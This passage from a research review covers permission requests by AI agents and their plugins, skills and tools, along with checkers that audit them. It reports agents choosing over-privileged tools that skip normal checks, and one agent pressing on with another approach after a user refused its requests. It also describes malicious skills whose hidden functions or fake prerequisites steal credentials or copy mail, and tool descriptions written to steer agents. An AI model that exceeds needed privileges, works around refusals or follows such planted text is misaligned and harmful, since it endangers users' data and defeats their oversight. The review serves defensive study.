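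Two thirds were also less likely to approve a request that did not match what they had asked for. But several interviewees found that an agent could stay within its permissions and still do too much. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several requests from Codex, which then continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals. An agent can't tell from a refusal alone whether the user objects to that one command or to what the command was meant to achieve.

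The respondents came from the researchers' professional contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and similar sources, and more than half worked in Sweden or Brazil. People with strong opinions about permissions were probably more likely to take part. The bigger problem is that respondents described their own behaviour. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, yet fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused an obviously dangerous command. These were different people in different circumstances, but the contrast is too large to assume the survey answers are accurate.

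### Samples, stakes and the phone record

| Study | Who took part | What was at stake | How many requests were bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 unpaid volunteers from social media | Nothing, in fixed scenarios | Half |
| Yan | 113 paid participants from outside the software industry | Nothing, in a simulated day | 7 of 18 |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid professional testers | Nothing, in a test environment | One planted command per session |
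| Salerno and colleagues | 18 interviewees and 115 survey respondents | Their own work, as they remembered it | Unknown |

Participants in the experiments could not lose money or files, which may have made them careless. People protecting their own bank account might refuse more. But Hossain's volunteers had no work of their own to finish, and on average half the requests they saw were unsafe, which would make most people more cautious. Even with the short description, they refused 45% of unsafe actions, about three times the rate among Anthropic's testers, who saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The commands and scenarios also differed, but ordinary use is more like the testers' situation. The 24.2% unsafe approval rate for the consequence statement is therefore probably lower than it would be in ordinary use.

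Small groups are another weakness. Hossain and colleagues had only 20 people per prompt and did not register their analysis in advance. Yan registered the analysis in advance, but recruited 19 of the 35 rule writers in a later round that assigned everyone to write rules. Among the people Yan had originally assigned at random, the gap between rule writing and case-by-case approval was 25.0 points, so the extra recruits did not create the result.

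Several findings about phone users recur among people who approve agents' actions. The refusal rate among Anthropic's testers fell, which is consistent with the fear of Android's designers that frequent prompts would teach people to agree without reading. Practitioners, like phone users, probably overstate how careful they are, and both groups are warier of unexpected requests. Yan's participants approved actions of a kind they had ruled out, and phone users in Portugal refused permissions they had earlier allowed, so people's earlier answers don't reliably predict their later ones.

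Stating a reason raised approval in some of the phone experiments, but this effect has not been tested for agents. None of the experiments with agents compared a persuasive description with a neutral one for the same action, even though a coding agent often writes the description in its own approval prompt.

In the study by Cao and colleagues, phone users refused 16.7% of requests, while Claude Code users refuse about 3%. The difference is probably due in part to the number of requests. The phone users made an average of 21 permission decisions in a month, while a developer using manual approval can face dozens or hundreds in a day.

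## Measurements of what software declares and what it can do

People who approve an agent's actions mostly judge a description, but researchers who have the software can compare the description with the program. For the receipts plugin, they would want to know which powers the developer declares, which the code and instructions could use, which the plugin uses in a particular run, and which the user's task needs.

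Because need varies with the user, most studies compare the powers that software declares with the powers it can use. By this test, a plugin is over-privileged if it requests a power that its code never uses, and it under-declares if it can use a power that its developer didn't declare. The test can pass software that requests more than its task requires. If the receipts plugin requested access to photos and its script uploaded them, the declaration would match the code, even though filing emailed receipts doesn't require the user's photos.

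### Reading code and running it

Researchers can find out what software could do by reading its code, usually with a program that looks for operations such as opening a file or connecting to a server. This method covers code that seldom runs, but it can also count code that never runs and miss operations that the software puts together only while running, for example by downloading a script. Researchers can also run the software in a sandbox and record what it does. The recording shows real behaviour, but only for the inputs and length of time they tried.

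Reading code and running it can give opposite results. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a scanner tested on nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. One server contained a command that executes any text it receives. Reading the server's code produced a risk score of 0, while running it produced 65.3, the highest score in the set. Pandey and colleagues found the reverse problem in agent skills. Some packages included a setup script that permanently changes the agent's configuration, but no skill file mentioned the script, so the agent in the sandbox never ran it.

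Researchers also have to decide what a declaration covers. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of file access by MCP servers, treats a tool's name, description and argument list as its declared contract. The researchers work out which files that contract justifies reading or writing in a particular installation, and a tool fails if it can reach any other file. A general file manager may therefore open any folder, while a tool described as working on one software project fails if it can read the user's login keys, even if the two tools have identical code.

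### Over-requesting on Android

Android made it easier to compare what an app declares with what it can do, because developers chose permissions from a fixed list and the system blocked everything else. But nobody outside Google had a reliable account of which operations needed which permission. The official documentation gave the requirement for only 78 functions. Felt, Chin and colleagues modified Android 2.2 to record every permission check, then used generated tests to call 85% of the functions that apps can reach (*Android Permissions Demystified*, 2011). They found 1,259 functions that check for a permission, and their results contradicted the documentation for six of the 78.

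Their program, Stowaway, reads a compiled app, lists the protected operations it uses, and works out the largest set of permissions it could need. Any other permission the app requests counts as unnecessary. Felt and colleagues applied Stowaway to 940 apps and checked 40 of them by hand. It had reported 42 unnecessary permissions in 18 of those 40 apps, and 39 of the reports were correct. The three errors came from gaps in the map of functions and permissions. Among the other 900 apps, Stowaway flagged 323, or about 36%.

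Stowaway's results are less reliable for 105 apps that choose which function to call while they are running, a technique called reflection, because it could not determine their choices. It flagged 53% of those apps as over-privileged, compared with 33% of the 795 apps it could analyze fully. After allowing for the error rate in the hand check, the researchers estimated that 30.4% of the 795 were over-privileged. They did not measure how many cases Stowaway missed. The true share may be higher because Stowaway counted code that could never run as a genuine use of a permission.

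The excess was usually small. Of the flagged apps, 56% had one unnecessary permission and 94% had four or fewer. Many of the extra requests looked like misunderstandings. Of the apps that needlessly requested the camera, 81% used the phone's own camera app, so they needed no camera permission themselves. Other developers copied wrong advice from message boards or forgot to remove a permission they had used for testing. Developers also had an incentive to request spare permissions early, because Android would not update an app automatically if the new version requested more.

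Later research shows that such figures depend heavily on the map. *NatiDroid* (2021) extended the map to Android's native code, the parts not written in Java. With either of two earlier maps, more than 95% of the apps tested appeared over-privileged. Each map wrongly flagged about 8,000 permissions across roughly 71% of the third-party apps. A map can also make unnecessary requests look justified if it contains extra links between functions and permissions. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) reports that PScout, a tool that read Android's source code instead of testing it, produced such links.

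Researchers have made similar comparisons for browser extensions and for voice apps on assistants such as Alexa. One group ran 48,332 extensions on web pages designed to trigger them. Another held generated conversations with 30,801 voice apps and compared the data the apps asked for with their stated policies. A third examined 199,295 Alexa apps. Pandey and colleagues, who summarise this work, say that developers in each of these ecosystems asked for more than they needed.

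### What agent skills declare

In agent skills, Pandey and colleagues mostly found the opposite error. They scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, in July and August 2026. They left out the most popular skills, which already receive scrutiny, and skills that nobody seemed to use. The model that read the packages listed the powers for which it found evidence. All but three of the skills also ran in the sandbox, and in most cases a model from a different company assessed the recording.

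Half of the skills showed evidence that they could run shell commands. The model found evidence of reading files in 35%, writing files in 31%, connecting to the network in 31% and using credentials such as passwords in 13%. In 397 skills it found both credential access and network access, which together could let a skill send the user's passwords elsewhere. These figures don't measure whether skills can do more than they need to, since a skill for publishing a website, for example, may need all of these capabilities.

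Authors declared very little of this. They filled in the optional list of pre-approved tools for 770 (12.7%) of the 6,061 skills with a readable header. The researchers compared those lists with what the model found for five kinds of power that could appear in both.

| The list compared with what the skill could do | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out at least one power | 300 | 39% |
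| Included at least one unused power | 147 | 19% |
| Did both | 157 | 20% |
| Matched | 166 | 22% |

If we count the 157 skills with both errors in each total, 59% under-declared and 39% over-declared. Skill authors tended to leave out shell commands and network connections, and to list file reading that the skill did not use. The 22% figure is, if anything, too high, because the format has no term for reading credentials or environment variables (settings that often contain passwords), so the comparison had to ignore both. Fewer than 3% of the skills with a readable header had a matching list.

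The error probably reversed because only Android enforced what was declared. An Android app failed if it tried to use a protected function without the permission, so its developer had to add the request. An unnecessary permission caused no failure. A skill's list restricts nothing, so leaving out the shell causes no error either. Pandey and colleagues give the same explanation, but they had no skills with enforced lists to test it on.

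"Under-declared" is also a harsh description of some of these lists. Listing a tool turns off approval questions for it, so an author who leaves out the shell may want users to approve each command. That is cautious, but it would mislead a reviewer who took the list for a full inventory of the tools the skill uses. The 304 over-declared lists are more directly harmful, because they remove approval questions for tools the skill doesn't need.

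The rate varied widely between marketplaces. On ClawHub, 88% of the skills with a list under-declared, compared with 31% on skillsmp. Prolific publishers may have influenced these rates, since one publisher supplied 266 of the 6,309 skills.

The sandbox recordings support the main finding only weakly. They show 91 of the declaring skills using one of the comparable powers, and 54 of those used a power missing from their list. Across the whole sample, the recordings show shell use for 518 skills, about one in twelve, although half of all skills seemed able to use a shell. Even that count may be an artefact, because a smaller group of skills had control runs, and shell use appeared in all of those too. The researchers also used a different model to read one batch of exactly 518 skills, so the count may reflect how they processed that batch.

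Three of the five authors work at Metano Labs, which built and operates the scanner. The paper discloses this interest and states that no third party evaluated the scanner. The company has not released its prompts or the full results, so nobody else can repeat the counts. When the researchers scanned 89 skills a second time, 84% received the same verdict. They also had 140 apparently harmless skills read in full, which revealed no missed threats. But both checks tested verdicts about malice. The declaration figures depend on the model's labels for what each skill can do, and the researchers had no independent answers to compare those labels with. The 59% is therefore a rough estimate. The finding that only one skill in eight declares anything is much more reliable, because it requires only counting a field in a header.

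Asking a model to write the declaration might not solve the problem. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark, AuthBench, in which coding agents often left out permissions that a task needed and added unnecessary ones.

### What written descriptions leave out

Most skills have no list, so a careful reader has to rely on the instruction file. In *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, Wen (2026) searched the instruction files of 878 cybersecurity skills for four aids that would help a person know what to expect.

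| Aid to comprehension | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Inputs, tools or prerequisites | 92.1% |
| The kind of output | 63.0% |
| Limits on what the skill covers | 51.4% |
| An example task or result | 19.0% |
| All four | 2.3% |

Authors supplied all four aids in only 20 of the 878 skills, fewer than the roughly 50 expected if the aids had occurred independently.

These figures are approximate because Wen used a program that matched headings and phrases, such as "Prerequisites" and "does not", and did not check its results against human coding. The phrase "does not" can appear in a sentence that has nothing to do with limits. A limit on coverage is also different from a limit on access. The receipts skill's file might include a note that the skill can't read handwritten receipts, but no mention that its script can open bank statements.

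Wen also tried to work out from the files alone how to test six skills that look for signs of intrusion in network records. One file, which contained a sample result, was enough to plan a test. The other five omitted details such as the exact command to run or the fields in the output, and Wen generally had to read the code to find them.

Descriptions of MCP tools can also mislead. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them, and judged 9.93% inconsistent. In their example, a tool described as a weather lookup also saves the city to a history file, updates a profile of the user and reports the query to an analytics service.

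The weather tool does more than its description discloses, but the most common mismatch was a description that promised features the code lacked. Such a description can lead an agent to pick the wrong tool, but it doesn't give the tool undisclosed powers. On these figures, the share of tools with undisclosed powers must be well below one in ten. Shi and colleagues also point out that mismatches can arise without bad intent, for example when a developer changes the code and forgets to update the description.

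### Harmful intent and excessive power

Pandey and colleagues gave each skill two separate scores, one for signs of malicious intent and one for exposure, meaning how much damage somebody could do with the skill's powers.

| Verdict on intent | Low exposure | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3,658 | 1,007 | 745 | 561 |
| Suspicious | 0 | 23 | 75 | 34 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | 52 | 154 |

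The scanner classified 338 skills (5.4%) as suspicious or malicious. It rated 1,306 (81%) of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure benign, so a marketplace that screened only for malice would let them all through. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were offensive security tools, which could be used for legitimate testing or for crime.

Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 and reported that 26.1% contained at least one "vulnerability" and 5.2% had a pattern strongly suggesting malicious intent. Its definition of a vulnerability includes deliberate attacks, careless code and habits that create risk, such as not specifying the version of a downloaded component. It also assigned severity to each pattern in advance, not to each skill, so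 collecting environment variables counts as high severity even though both attackers and ordinary programs read passwords from them. Two experts labelled 200 skills by hand. Of the skills that the scanner had flagged, 86.7% did contain a vulnerability, and the scanner had found 82.5% of all the vulnerable skills in the sample. The experts recorded whether a vulnerability was present, not whether the author meant harm.

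Several of the same researchers set a stricter standard in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and found suspicious patterns in 4,287. They ran those skills in sandboxes stocked with fake credentials, and two researchers then reviewed every skill that behaved suspiciously. They confirmed 157 as malicious, 0.16% of all the skills collected, and the marketplaces removed all 157.

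That figure is a minimum because each run lasted at most 60 seconds. The researchers examined 413 of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed, and 93% contained triggers that had not fired in that time. If all such skills were attacks, the malicious share would be about 4%. But a dormant trigger may be harmless, so these studies leave a wide range of plausible rates.

In 115 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills (73.2%), both reviewers found at least one function that nobody could have inferred from the public description. Nearly half of these hidden functions connected to undisclosed servers, and 18% ran only under certain conditions. A skill called `math-calculator` gave an attacker remote control of the computer. Another, called `email`, secretly sent the attacker a copy of every message. A request to send mail on the user's behalf would have accurately described that skill's technical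 permission without revealing the copying.

One attacker using templates published 54.1% of the 157 skills, so the 73.2% partly reflects that attacker's methods. Of the 632 vulnerabilities the researchers counted in these skills, 84% were in the instruction files, not in scripts, so somebody who read a whole file might have noticed what its short description concealed.

Other collections contain the same kind of disguise. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports that 82 of 131 confirmed malicious skills combined an innocent cover story with a hidden attack. One told users to download a "driver package", which sounds plausible for software that connects to other systems. *MalSkillBench* (2026) reports that 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub (86.3%) required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. The researchers attribute this uniformity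 to a few large campaigns.

A fake prerequisite is itself a capability request. The attacker openly asks for permission to install something but gives a false reason, so comparing the request with the action would reveal no mismatch. *MalSkillBench* describes attackers presenting credential theft as setting up a login and file collection as synchronising context. Exposing the lie would require examining the downloaded program or what it does afterwards.

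### Agents that choose more power than a task needs

Excessive power can also come from the agent's choice of tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent has to change the name of an employee's manager, and any of six tools can do it. Three ordinary tools make the change through the company's normal personnel system. The other three are more powerful and skip that system's checks, for example by writing directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error. The benchmark counts a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried all three ordinary ones.

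The 11 models chose a powerful tool at rates ranging from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Errors made this choice more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the test on eight models. It also recorded whether an agent used a powerful tool at any point, and whether it finished the task without one.

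| Model | Over-privileged, original test | Over-privileged, repeat | Used a powerful tool at any point, repeat | Finished without one, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

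Llama's rate fell by more than three quarters, possibly because the two teams ran the models under different settings. A single score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave elsewhere. The benchmark's definition of over-privileged use matters even more. Kimi usually tried each ordinary tool once and then turned to a powerful one. The original measure doesn't count this as over-privileged, but the extra power was unnecessary because every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. Claude seldom used powerful tools, but it usually reported the errors and stopped without finishing the task.

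Parkinson and colleagues then added a short label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". This reduced over-privileged choices on every model that made them often enough to measure. Labels giving response times did not, so the reduction was due to the information about power, not just the extra text. On four models, however, the labels mostly delayed the use of powerful tools until the ordinary ones had each failed once. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least power necessary worked better, raising the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B finished without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

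Accurate declarations could help agents as well as people, but an agent may read a limit and still exceed it. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a skill's full instructions, including what the skill was and wasn't allowed to do. The models then had to name the tools they would use for 1,543 requests involving email, shopping and files. Depending on the model, 45.2% to 66.6% of the answers failed, usually because the model chose tools beyond those it needed.

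An answer counted as over-privileged if it included any tool outside the reference set, even one with no more power than the tools in the set, so the overall rates probably exaggerate the danger. But this strict scoring doesn't easily explain why the models failed much more often on requests close to the skill's written limits (71.1% to 96.0%) than on clear requests (4.5% to 50.9%). The tests didn't include the newest models, whose rates may differ.

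## Tests of automated checkers that read descriptions

A program that reads only the receipts plugin's description can check whether the text gives a reason for each power the plugin requests. Filing emailed receipts is a reason to read mail, but not to read the address book. It can't check whether the code does what the description says, or whether a particular user needs the feature. Researchers first built such checkers for Android apps, which came with a public description and a list of permissions from a fixed vocabulary.

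### WHYPER and AutoCog

*WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) presents a program that searches an app's description for sentences explaining why it needs a given permission. The program analyses the grammar of each sentence and builds a tree that separates things from the actions performed on them. It then compares the tree with a map of the permission, which the researchers derived from Android's developer documentation. The map for reading contacts lists what an address book holds, such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays, and what a program can do with each.

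One app's description included the phrase "share the yoga exercise to your friends via Email and SMS". WHYPER finds neither "contact" nor a synonym in the sentence, so it tries the other entries in the map and finds "email". It then matches the action connected to that word, "share", with "send", which the map lists as something a program can do with email. It therefore marks the sentence as a reason to read the user's contacts.

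The sentence shows only that the app might need the permission. Pandita and colleagues point out that an app can instead open Android's address book and let the user pick a person, which requires no permission. Whether this app needed the permission depends on how its developer wrote it.

To test WHYPER, the researchers read 9,953 sentences from the descriptions of 581 popular apps that requested access to contacts, the calendar or the microphone. They marked 763 sentences as explaining one of these permissions. WHYPER marked 751 sentences, and 622 of those were correct, a precision of 82.8%. It therefore found 81.5% of the 763 explanatory sentences (its recall).

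A simple keyword search had about the same recall as WHYPER, but its precision was roughly 42 points lower. For contacts, it wrongly marked 265 sentences, including one that began "contact me if there is a bad translation", while WHYPER wrongly marked 18. WHYPER's mistakes came partly from the limits of Android's documentation. It missed "Blow into the mic to extinguish the flame like a real candle" because nothing in the documentation connects blowing with recording sound.

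AutoCog (2014) learned its associations from apps instead. According to their patent application, hosted by Justia, its developers collected the descriptions and permissions of 37,845 apps and scored how strongly each phrase was associated with each permission. The score combines two proportional increases. The first, *a*, is the increase in how often apps request the permission when their descriptions contain the phrase or a similar one. The second, *b*, is the increase in how often descriptions contain the phrase when the app requests the permission. The score is their harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is high only when both are high. For example, 17.3% of the apps requested the camera. If 52% of the apps that mentioned barcodes requested it, *a* would be about 2, because the rate would have tripled. A word like "game", which is common across all kinds of descriptions, would score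 poorly.

AutoCog keeps the 500 best phrases for each permission and pairs them with nearby words, so that "scan" with "barcode" indicates the camera permission. To check a new description, it looks for pairs with a similar meaning, using a similarity measure based on Wikipedia articles.

AutoCog's developers compared its answers with human readers' judgements of whole descriptions. Across 11 permissions, it averaged 92.6% precision and 92.0% recall. They also ran WHYPER on ten of these permissions, where it had 85.5% precision and 66.5% recall. For example, human readers found a reason for the camera permission in 73 descriptions. AutoCog recognised 67 of them, but WHYPER recognised only 26 because the documentation it relies on doesn't mention uses such as scanning barcodes.

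These averages leave out three permissions, including reading the call log and making phone calls. Human readers found a reason for these permissions in at most 10% of descriptions, which gave AutoCog too few examples to learn from. An auditor might particularly want help with such permissions.

AutoCog learns from existing apps, so it also learns their developers' habits. If most wallpaper apps requested location to show advertisements, AutoCog could learn that the word "wallpaper" explains a request for location. The patent application acknowledges that the method picks up some phrases that don't directly explain a permission. This is a serious weakness in a checker meant to find excessive requests, because the more common an excessive request is, the more likely the checker is to treat it as normal.

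Later researchers replaced hand-built language rules with neural networks. Feichtner and Gruber (2020), in *Understanding Privacy Awareness in Android App Descriptions*, tested one on 77,000 descriptions and reported a precision of 71% to 93%, depending on the group of permissions. But even a better checker can use only what the description says. Pandita and colleagues say that a developer can lie and that WHYPER doesn't try to detect it. They assumed that people reading the description before installing the app would notice a strange claim.

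### Why rare problems produce false alarms

AutoCog's published scores measure how well it finds descriptions that explain a permission. An auditor would want an alarm when the explanation is missing, and the same results show how well that would work. Human readers found no explanation in 994 of the 1,785 cases. AutoCog would have raised an alarm for 936 of these (94%) and for 63 of the 791 cases that did have an explanation (8%), so 94% of its 999 alarms would have been correct.

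So many of the alarms are correct because missing explanations were so common. The table applies the same two rates to 10,000 permission requests.

| Requests with no explanation | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56%, as in the AutoCog test | 5,244 | 353 | 94% |
| 5% | 471 | 757 | 38% |
| 1% | 94 | 788 | 11% |

The checker is equally good in every row, but when problems are rare, the few acceptable requests it wrongly flags in each hundred outnumber the problems it finds. If a store required an explanation for every permission, problems would probably become rarer as developers complied, moving the store down this table, and its reviewers would spend more of their time on false alarms.

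A missing explanation is also weak evidence that a request is bad. More than half of the cases in the AutoCog test had none, and there is no reason to think that most of those apps misused their permissions. The developers may just not have explained them. Other evidence can remove some of these false alarms. *Revisiting Description To Behavior Fidelity* reports that adding information from privacy policies and code removed 8.1% to 65.5% of the false positives of earlier systems that used only descriptions and permissions.

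### A language model that labels tools

Agent tools often have no list of permissions to compare with their descriptions, so a checker first has to work out what each tool can do. Yan left such a checker out of participants' sessions in the experiment on user-written rules and tested it separately. The checker, a language model called Claude Sonnet 5, reads a tool's name, description and argument list. It labels the actions the tool can perform, such as reading, deleting, sending or spending, and records whether the tool handles sensitive data and whether it affects anything outside the user's own environment.

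Three people labelled 120 tools drawn from a collection of 538. Yan used 20 of these to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test it. In the test, the model chose exactly the same set of actions as the people 69.0% of the time and the same main action 90.0% of the time. If people labelled a mail tool "read" and "send", with "read" as its main action, a model that answered only "read" would pass on the second, looser measure despite missing the tool's ability to send mail to other people.

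Yan also compared the model with simpler methods on all 120 tools, including the 20 used to refine its instructions.

| Method | Same set of actions | Same main action |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Broad read, write and admin scopes | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Labels of the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

Keyword matching identified the main action fairly well, presumably because many tools have names like `delete_file`. The model had a larger advantage in finding the complete set. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so accuracy on an ordinary collection might be higher.

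The people who supplied the correct answers also saw only the name, description and argument list, and didn't run the tools or read their code. The 90.0% therefore measures agreement about what the text means, not about what the tools do. If the receipts plugin's mail server described a tool as "Finds receipts in the user's inbox" but the tool's code also uploaded them, the model and all three people would probably label it "read", and the test would count the model's label as correct.

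The errors would matter if software enforced the labels, even when the descriptions were honest. Yan simulated a user who had set a "never" rule for each kind of action. The model's labels would have let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked, and would have blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the first figure to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. It didn't help more because only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

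The model's labels were also inconsistent. Yan selected ten difficult tools and ten clear ones and had the model label each tool ten times. Its action labels changed between runs for five of the difficult tools and none of the clear ones. A developer whose tool failed the check might therefore pass by submitting the same description again. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

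### Comparing descriptions with code

Li and colleagues note that Agent Skills, the common format for skills, does not verify that a skill's instructions match its description. Several systems from 2026 try to check this automatically. The check can be simple when the declaration is precise. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the example of a skill that summarises web pages and declares two powers, fetching pages from one domain and reading from a cache folder. A program that scans the script finds a third power, writing to the cache, which the script needs because it stores each page there before reading it. The operator can then add the missing power to the declaration or change the script.

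Ordinary descriptions rarely match code so closely. One phrase, such as "syncs your email", may correspond to a dozen steps in several files. A skill's text can also be part of its implementation, since an instruction to upload a result makes the agent upload it. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) therefore treats a skill's metadata as the declaration, and its code and instructions together as the behaviour.

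*SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to decide whether each passage of a skill's text states what the skill offers, tells the agent how to do it, or does both. It uses conventional program analysis to determine what the code does. It then links related statements into two networks, one for what the skill declares and one for what it does, and checks whether each behaviour in either network has a match in the other. It reports a behaviour as undeclared only if it has finished searching the declarations for a match. If that search is incomplete, it records the answer as unknown.

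The researchers tested SkillConsist on 633 human-reviewed skills, of which 319 were inconsistent. It identified inconsistent skills with 86.85% precision and 89.03% recall. It was much less reliable at locating the problem, with 67.60% precision and 58.14% recall across 442 marked inconsistencies. So a reviewer could often trust the warning but would still have to search the package for the reason.

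About half of the test skills were inconsistent, so the precision would be lower in a collection with fewer inconsistent skills. The figures imply that SkillConsist wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 consistent skills, or 13.7%. If one skill in ten were inconsistent, the same rates would give 89 correct warnings and 123 false ones for every 1,000 skills.

Inconsistency may be more common than that, though. The test set contained the 500 most-downloaded skills on the ClawHub marketplace and 133 packages from an earlier collection. Even if all 133 packages were inconsistent, at least 186 of the 500 popular skills were too. But an inconsistency can be as minor as a wrong default file format or a promised feature that doesn't exist. A store that rejected every inconsistent skill would lose over a third of its most popular ones, and most of the rejections might not involve excessive power.

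Shi and colleagues found that a language model's answers about MCP tools depend on how the question is worded. The model may miss subtle differences if asked to confirm that a description matches the code, and may wrongly infer suspicious intent if asked to find differences. Their checker therefore prompts the model with both questions and compares the explanations. If the answers conflict, it prompts the model again to resolve the conflict. They report that this improved both precision and recall.

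All these systems test whether a description is accurate, so they can still pass a skill or tool that takes more power than its task needs, as long as the description discloses it.

### How far scanners agree

ClawHub runs several scanners on each skill, so researchers can compare their results on a large scale. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines the results for 67,453 skill versions. VirusTotal checks files and web addresses against about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. A second scanner looks for suspicious patterns in code and text, such as exposed passwords. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, comes closest to auditing a capability request because it partly relies on a language model to judge a skill's instructions and declared capabilities.

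At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, just over half of the total. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and 468 skills were flagged by all three. Koc and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two scanners agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. It ranged from 0.045 to 0.082 across the three pairs of scanners.

Part of this disagreement arises because SkillSpector flags so many skills. It flagged 48.7% of all skills, compared with 7.7% for VirusTotal and 6.6% for the pattern scanner. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the pattern scanner did, but both flagged only 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged. That overlap could not have exceeded 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the pattern scanner did. Different flag rates explain little of the disagreement between VirusTotal and the pattern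 scanner, which flag similar numbers of skills. VirusTotal flagged only 13% of the skills that the pattern scanner did.

The scanners also look for different things. The table shows how often each one flagged skills that ClawHub's final review classified as clean, suspicious or malicious.

| Scanner | Clean (41,743) | Suspicious (25,504) | Malicious (206) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 4.4% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
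| Pattern scanner | 3.2% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 32.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

SkillSpector flagged most of the suspicious skills but few of the malicious ones. Koc and colleagues attribute the misses to malware hidden in bundled files, which antivirus engines examine but SkillSpector might not.

However, the final review is not an independent standard, because a language model made almost all of the decisions after receiving the scanners' results. Its agreement with SkillSpector may partly reflect two models reading the same text in the same way. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They work for NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation, whose registry is ClawHub, so they were also studying their own organisations' systems.

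SkillSpector's warnings about data leaving the user's computer appeared on 2.9% of clean skills and 3.9% of suspicious ones, so they barely separated the two groups. Whether sending data out is suspicious depends on the skill's purpose. For example, an email summariser that sends its summaries to a channel the user has chosen is supposed to send data out.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared three ClawHub scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers with software security experience independently judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. Their standard was close to asking whether a request is justified. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, but not for a sensitive power alone, and they passed a skill if its purpose, disclosure and safeguards looked adequate.

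The researchers drew the sample from 276 skills for which they could match every file to an archived copy, and they weighted the results to represent that group. The last row of the table, calculated from their figures, shows what would happen if a store acted on a warning from any of the three.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | Acceptable skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67.4% | 61.1% | 18.7% |
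| Pattern scanner | 74.8% | 21.7% | 4.6% |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% | 25.1% | 15.5% |
| Any of the three | about 57% | about 65% | about 31% |

The language model found the most problems but missed nearly four in ten. The other two scanners would have added only a few more, while flagging many more acceptable skills. The combination might do better against malware, which VirusTotal is designed to catch. The reviewers thought 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged deserved a flag, so a lack of warnings was weak evidence that a skill was acceptable.

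These rates come from a small and unusual group, of which the reviewers flagged about 39% after weighting. In a marketplace with fewer problems, the same language model would have much lower precision. If it wrongly flagged 18.7% of 60,000 acceptable skills, it would produce more than 11,000 false alarms.

### When the text can influence the checker

WHYPER could misread a sentence, but its rules stayed the same whatever text it read. A language model receives its instructions and the text it has to judge in the same form, so the text can change how the model judges as well as what it concludes. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the AI Agent* that agents treat tool descriptions as trusted background, which lets a malicious description steer their behaviour. Their model-based auditor treats everything it examines as untrusted, because the same text could mislead it too.

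Evidence that wording changes a model's decisions comes mostly from agents choosing tools. In the repeat of ToolPrivBench, accurate labels about tools' power made models less likely to choose unnecessarily powerful tools. False labels could presumably make them more likely to choose such tools.

Shi and colleagues warn that a developer who overstates what a tool does can accidentally steer an agent's choice. An attacker can also do this deliberately. Meng and colleagues cite 2025 research in which text planted in tool descriptions steered agents towards the attacker's chosen tool.

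Choosing a tool is a different task from auditing one, so these results don't show how often a checker would approve a tool because of how its description was worded. Yan measured accuracy on ordinary text and did not test misleading descriptions, so neither the 69.0% nor the 90.0% shows how well the classifier would do against a developer who wanted to fool it. Testing this would require descriptions written by people who were trying to get an unjustified power approved and who could revise their wording after each refusal.

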